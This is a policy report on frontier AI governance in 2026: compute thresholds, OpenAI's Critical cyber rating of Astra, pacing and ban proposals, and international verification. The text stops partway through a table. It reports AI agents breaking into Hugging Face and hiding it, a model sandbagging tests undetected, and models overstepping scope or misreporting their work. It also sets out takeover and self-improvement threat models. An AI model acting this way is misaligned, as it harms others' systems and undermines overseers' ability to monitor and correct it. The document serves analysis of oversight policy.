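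The AGI claims were probably a minor cause of the response as a whole. If an independent body had announced on 7 September that Astra was not AGI, AI agents would still have entered other organisations' systems, voters would still have disliked data centres, and the accord's four commitments would have made just as much sense. The order's opening section might have been more awkward to write, but its definition would have worked equally well.

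The growing ability of AI models was a major cause of the response, whether or not anyone called them AGI. It prompted the review in June, when models could already find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. It also made the incidents possible and gave executives a reason to ask for a slower pace.

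## Laws and company rules triggered by computing power or dangerous capability

Laws in the European Union and three US states place duties on developers of advanced AI without requiring anyone to decide whether AGI exists. The duties apply mainly when a developer trains a model using more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. AI companies' own safety policies rely more on capability thresholds, which a model crosses when tests show it can do something specific and dangerous.

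### The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because the model is unusually capable or many businesses use it.

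Developers can estimate training compute in advance. For a typical language model, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens therefore needs

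6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is just over the threshold. With 4.1 trillion tokens, the same model would fall just below it and be almost as capable. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes out at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk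 uses, but not those for general-purpose models.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

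The Commission does not have to wait for a company's declaration, unlike the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. But it can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The Commission may know that a very large model is in training and still be unable to examine it before release.

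### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, uses a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. Most of the law's duties also depend on the developer's revenue, so they apply to only a handful of companies.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
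| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each large developer writes its own framework for assessing and limiting this risk, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The law does not set a maximum level of risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which most of the duties begin, so a company might care more about the bad publicity than about the fine.

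In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The state has now opened registration for large developers, and fines for a first violation will be up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

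The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits in the White House accord are voluntary.

OpenAI responds to the California law and the EU's code of practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its main safety policy. The company explains there that its own policy does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

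### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills before Congress would add federal powers that the state laws lack. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act in summer 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would require developers to report incidents and undergo audits. Its requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organisations that assess developers, which might stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor.

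The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that such an order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to keep the technical means to shut them down. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a system caused certain kinds of catastrophe.

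The Frontier Act's emergency power would therefore be available earlier, but its use would be easier to dispute, because people can disagree about whether a risk is imminent much more easily than about whether a catastrophe has happened. A shutdown order would also do little about a model that its developer had released for public download, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

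Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expect Lieu to press for his bill in the new Congress, but say the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while Trump is president.

### Why compute thresholds age

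Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today using 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. The new model would be no less dangerous, but the law would no longer presume it posed a systemic risk.

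The threshold can also become too strict as chips get cheaper. More companies can then afford to train models with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and regulators may spend their time on models well behind the leading ones. A revenue condition spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

Models can also improve after training, with no increase in their training compute. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or giving it better tools, can have a similar effect.

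The formula covers the initial training on text but not later training by trial and error, which has become a larger part of the total training. It also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Two engineers could therefore reach different totals for the same model, which matters if one total is above the threshold and the other is below it.

Lawmakers anticipated some of these problems. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Compute also has an advantage over any test of ability, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. That makes it useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, even though it is a poor indicator of danger.

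### How OpenAI defines a critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has "High" and "Critical" thresholds.

In cybersecurity, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

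A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore writes the rule, tests its models against it and certifies the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that other developers' policies also include conditions for halting development.

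The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not forbid the company from releasing a Critical model. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* required OpenAI to score each model again after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that then scored "medium" or below, and had to stop developing any that still scored "critical". Under the 2025 version, OpenAI instead asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This may be more sensible, since safeguards can block the use of a model's underlying ability without removing it, but it leaves outsiders without a second score to check.

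### From Astra's rating to a cancelled release

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, some OpenAI agents running on a model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. The pause did not involve a capability threshold.

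On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had not finished its tests, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Paused some advanced training for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
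| 7 August | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security | Early results meant it could not rule out a Critical rating |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | It wanted safer training systems and better evidence that its models behaved as intended |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in protected software |
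| 3 September | Released Astra with restrictions | It judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 28 September | Confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than required at staying within its instructions and reporting its work |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

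This is strong evidence that Astra could attack well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because the published examples are mostly of browsers and an operating system. OpenAI was still right to give the rating, since a mistaken rating would mainly have wasted its time and computing power, while missing a real danger could have been much worse.

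Before releasing the model, OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of whether the model could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining requests got past Astra's own refusals, so safety also depended on separate software that monitors for misuse. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

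OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with its usual cyber safeguards off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without being detected. This matters for every capability threshold, because a model could stay below the threshold by hiding an ability.

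OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for different reasons. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. The newspaper also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

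OpenAI therefore cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet a standard for behaviour, not because it was found to be too capable. The company had already released a Critical model that month and continued to release them. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra more widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the cancellation as part of a policy of slowing down when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

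Outsiders cannot easily tell how consistently OpenAI applies its standard for behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the original Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain gave no pass mark to show why one model was acceptable and the other was not. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better in other respects.

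In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions. A competitor with lower standards could have released a similar model. The US government's pre-release review is voluntary, and the state laws leave the decision to the developer. The Frontier Act would let an official overrule the developer, but only if the risk were catastrophic and imminent. A model that sometimes misreports its own work might not meet that threshold.

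### How likely a danger must be before acting

OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out a Critical rating. This was reasonable because a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger is unlikely. The less burdensome the precaution, the less likely the danger has to be to justify it.

Let C be the cost of taking a measure needlessly, L the loss from failing to take it when the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of not acting is p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

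p > C / (C + L).

The table uses made-up costs and sets L at 20.

| Measure | C | Worth taking if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring incident reports | 1 | 5% |
| Delaying one model | 5 | 20% |
| Halting all frontier training for a year | 10 | 33% |

Now suppose officials put the probability of danger at 10%, and a credible finding that AGI has arrived raises it to 25%. The finding changes only whether delaying a model is justified. Incident reports were already worth requiring at 10%, and a year's halt still isn't justified at 25%. A single finding about AGI therefore can't set the timing of every measure, and a government that waited for it before acting would require incident reports too late.

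The probability also depends on which danger a measure addresses. Evidence that a model can break into well-protected computers should greatly increase concern about cyberattacks but have little effect on concern about unemployment. If AGI were defined as the ability to do most people's jobs, a finding that it had arrived might increase concern about unemployment much more than concern about cyberattacks.

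The rule assumes that a measure prevents the whole loss. If delaying a model prevented only half of it, L would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. C should also include lost benefits. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has begun to fix them. Withholding such a model from everyone would stop attackers from misusing it, but would also leave those flaws open to attackers who found them another way.

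L is the hardest number to agree on. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might set it at 1,000 instead of 20, which would justify even a year's halt if the danger were more than about 1% likely. People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree completely about what to do.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think a company's declaration of AGI should not change policy. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was impossible to mistake and whose power did not depend on millions of firms learning to use it. AGI would have no such moment, and its economic effects would build up gradually whether or not anyone had announced it. Developers would have to turn a model into products, and firms would then have to try them, reorganise their work and retrain their staff, all of which takes time. Laws may have to change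 as well, which would also take time. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may only be able to say in retrospect when AGI arrived.

The argument also applies to military and economic rivalry, where it challenges the claim that the first country to build AGI wins. On this view, building AGI a few months before a rival does not automatically give a country a lasting advantage, because much depends on how well each country uses the technology.

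The argument that AGI is not a milestone is convincing for most jobs, where using a new system well means changing how people work together, but less so for deliberate harm. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for a regulator, so a model that can do it becomes dangerous as soon as the criminal has access. This is a reason to have capability thresholds for specific dangers, but not to treat AGI as a milestone.

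A stronger reply is that a single threshold could matter a great deal if AI can automate AI research. Slow adoption across the economy would not delay this automation, because the company that builds the model can start using it the same day. If the model helps to build a better one, which then helps to build another, progress could accelerate before most firms have adopted the original.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The company's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, or 13 generations a year instead of two or three. OpenAI's policy is to halt development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

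OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives some evidence of movement in this direction. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model the company has released with that rating. High is a much lower bar, which a model meets if it helps roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The tests include finding out why an experiment failed and training a small language model faster. Mowshowitz saw a huge jump on the training task but thought there were too few tests to give a full picture.

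Faster assistants speed up only part of the work. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Experiments need scarce chips, and large training runs take weeks however quickly someone writes the code. Safety work also takes time, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. These limits make very rapid progress less likely but do not rule it out, because AI could ease some of them, for example by choosing better experiments.

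The reply does not show that AGI itself is a milestone. A system could excel at AI research but fail most definitions of AGI because it can't run a shop or remember a customer. Another system could match the average adult at nearly everything and still not be good enough to improve on the work of OpenAI's researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of self-accelerating progress, so they could accept the threshold for AI research ability and still reject AGI as a milestone.

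Developers first use their models for research inside their own companies, so a warning would have to come from there. The Commission's power to evaluate a model would come too late if the developer kept the model to itself. California's law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Frontier Act would go further by letting the commerce secretary restrict internal use before a release, but officials would have to know about the danger in time.

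## Proposals to slow, ban or jointly control development

Most of the rules in force in 2026 let a developer go ahead once it has tested its model and adopted safeguards. The head of Anthropic has proposed limiting how fast companies improve their models, two members of Congress have proposed banning the most powerful models, and experts and governments have suggested international agreements. A claim that AGI has arrived would matter most under the proposed ban, because it defines forbidden systems partly by comparing them with people.

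### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to "pace the frontier", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down, neither of which depends on whether AGI has arrived. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions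 of dollars of damage.

Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. They would keep training models, but would take "adequate time" to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Adequate time is a matter of judgement, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a company had complied.

| Step | Who has to act | Position by early December 2026 |
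|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access inside each company | Each developer | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government help | Six companies have signed the White House accord, which sets no speed limit |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and its allies | Washington has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

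Anthropic committed itself unilaterally only to the evaluators, so the essay did not oblige it to slow down.

Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers is a different policy from slowing research, because it does nothing about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the company.

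OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks after the essay. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model rated High for self-improvement, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These releases broke no promise, because nobody had agreed to a limit. Neither company had published a schedule, so the releases don't show whether they had slowed down.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

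In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts it would constrain companies, because they could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously. He also says companies are not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, this is a serious weakness, because the plan relies on evaluators to verify everything else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* takes a similar view of who should decide, at least on paper, and would leave the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

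### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day Brockman said that Astra might be AGI. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people at a broad range of cognitive tasks. The definition also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

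A system that only matches people in this way is AGI under many definitions, not superintelligence, so the bill as first summarised would have banned AGI under the name "superintelligence".

The sponsors had narrowed the wording by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The clause on disempowering humanity remained, but the table applies only the comparison with human performance.

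| System | "Match or exceed", broad range | "Exceeds", most domains |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks but surpasses them at few | Banned | Allowed |
| Meets OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Banned | Probably banned |
| "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's scale: equals the median skilled adult at most tasks | Banned | Depends on which people count |
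| Plays chess better than anyone and does nothing else | Allowed | Allowed |

The new wording allows a system that only equals people, but it would probably still forbid the kind of system that OpenAI's Charter describes as the company's goal. It also doesn't specify which people to compare the system with. A model as good at law as the median lawyer would outperform nearly everyone in the general public but only half of lawyers.

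An arrival claim could then become evidence against the person who made it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a public statement that a model is AGI would help to show that its maker knew of the danger. If the first version of the ban had been in force when Brockman told reporters "I do think we're there", his remark would have helped to show this, but it would not have proved that Astra met the legal definition, because he gave no definition of his own. Companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Executives would probably stop making arrival claims. They would also have a reason to avoid any test that might show their model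 met the legal definition, unless the law made testing compulsory.

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so in practice it would certify whether a system is superintelligent. It would also approve advanced systems before release.

The ban could also cover existing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a prohibition on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without being detected, which is arguably a form of deception. The number of models covered would depend on how much of each ability the department tolerated.

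The bill would also pause advanced development, without anyone having to decide what counts as AGI. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Meta's Llama 3.1 passed in 2024, though the department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong the pause by failing to staff the department, or end it quickly by approving weak rules.

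According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which developers do to make models safer as well as more capable. Unless the rules make an exception, a company that found a dangerous fault in its model might be unable to correct it through further training.

Several current employees of AI companies back the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the then Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improved its chances somewhat, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. But the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first,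 and Trump could veto a new one. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI's dangers, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

### What governments and experts propose internationally

In May 2025 a panel of experts led by the futurist Jerome Glenn reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents that cannot bind governments. Its report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), recommended a global observatory to track progress and give early warning, an international certification system, a UN framework convention on AGI, and a study of whether to set up a UN agency. The observatory could start work without an agreed definition of AGI, but a convention whose duties began when AGI arrived would need one, because governments that disagreed about whether AGI had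 arrived would also disagree about whether their duties had begun.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham worries about a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a useful place to negotiate but also makes strict terms unlikely.

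Chinese statements have been mixed. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. But in November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

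Chinese officials may therefore share the worry but reject Amodei's terms, which include strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. However, an essay in a party journal does not establish the government's negotiating position.

Trump also opposed international control. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The planned hotline came out of Xi's visit to Washington later that week. It could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would help with the instability that RAND's Mitre warned about, but it would not slow either country down. Representative Ro Khanna wanted more, including an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

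### Testing the case for slowing down

The full case for a joint slowdown has four premises:

1. Advanced AI poses a severe risk.
2. Extra time would reduce the risk.
3. An agreement or law can bind rivals.
4. Outsiders can check that everyone complies.

A company that delays its own model needs only the first two to hold, while a treaty needs all four. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that they all hold.

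The incidents of summer 2026 are good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic disclosed three cases and Meta one. But the incidents caused little damage, and Meta's happened after someone misconfigured a test and gave the model internet access. Better security might prevent many such failures without slowing progress. Amodei's forecast of a takeover of the internet goes well beyond this evidence, although it will be easy to judge because he expects the takeover by September 2027 at the latest.

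Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act or deceive coherently, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes that an extra year or two now, spent studying models that do misbehave, could greatly reduce the danger. This is plausible, but only if companies use the time for safety research. A pause can also lead to faster progress afterwards. If the supply of chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers could then start training runs four times as large as before, and the jump in ability might be more abrupt than if they had never stopped.

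Binding rivals is difficult even within one country. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, proposed that developers stop work when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It set out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement, and identified antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also found that fear of antitrust scrutiny discourages companies from working together. Legislation would solve this problem because the government would impose the limit, which would also bind companies that didn't want to join an agreement.

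OpenAI's older promise to hold back, in its Charter, does depend on AGI. OpenAI says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project "comes close to building AGI before we do". No outside body decides when a rival is close enough. If Brockman was right that OpenAI reached AGI with one of its own models, the promise may never apply.

Whether countries would agree to limit or share development depends heavily on what each government thinks it would gain by winning the race to AGI. In this made-up example, higher numbers are better for the country choosing.

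| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 2 here because an uncontrolled system would also endanger the country that built it. If the rival slows with probability q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is better when q is above one half, and inspections help by raising q. But if racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and inspections without penalties would not change that. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" implies a value like 4 for racing alone, while Amodei's fear of losing control implies one closer to 2.

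### The case against slowing down

Competition with China is the most influential objection in Washington, and Amodei accepts much of it. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to leave room for a slower pace. If American companies are a year ahead, they can lose six months and still lead, provided that Chinese developers don't speed up or steal their models. He therefore wants tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. These measures would make a slowdown acceptable to Washington, but Beijing resents them, and China has little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind.

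This objection does not rule out a slowdown that China joins. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also stopped, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met.

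Delay also leads to more deaths if AI would have prevented them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay led to a million more deaths from disease. It would still save lives on balance if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If the worst realistic catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay would have to reduce its probability by more than 10 percentage points. People who agree about the benefits of AI may therefore disagree about slowing down because they disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility.

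A third complaint is that a slowdown protects the companies already in front. They can afford evaluators and lawyers, and a limit on progress makes it harder for others to catch up. *Please Look Up*, by saanyaojha, describes a proposal by Hassabis for a US-led standards body that the industry would fund but not govern, modelled partly on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Even if the body's governors were independent, the largest companies would probably provide much of its money and expertise. Rules that bind only the leaders, such as a speed limit on the most advanced models, carry less risk of protecting them, because a company two years behind could keep going at full speed until it reached the limit.

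Governments may also be bad enforcers. An authoritarian state could sign an agreement, publicly slow its civilian companies and continue development in a military laboratory. In a democracy, a department that approves some models and destroys others could favour companies that please the president. Courts and an independent board would help prevent this in the United States, but they would have no authority over a laboratory in China. Casar replies that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a regulator, but it does not show that the regulator should be able to ban a technology or that other countries would follow.

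Public opinion favours some form of slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would accept a slowdown if it meant falling behind China.

### What inspectors could and could not verify

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an introduction for general readers, explains why a slowdown by one country alone would fail and surveys ways to check a joint one. Some work without the other country's cooperation, while others need its consent. Large sites and hardware are the easiest things to check, and research is among the hardest.

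| What to check | How | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
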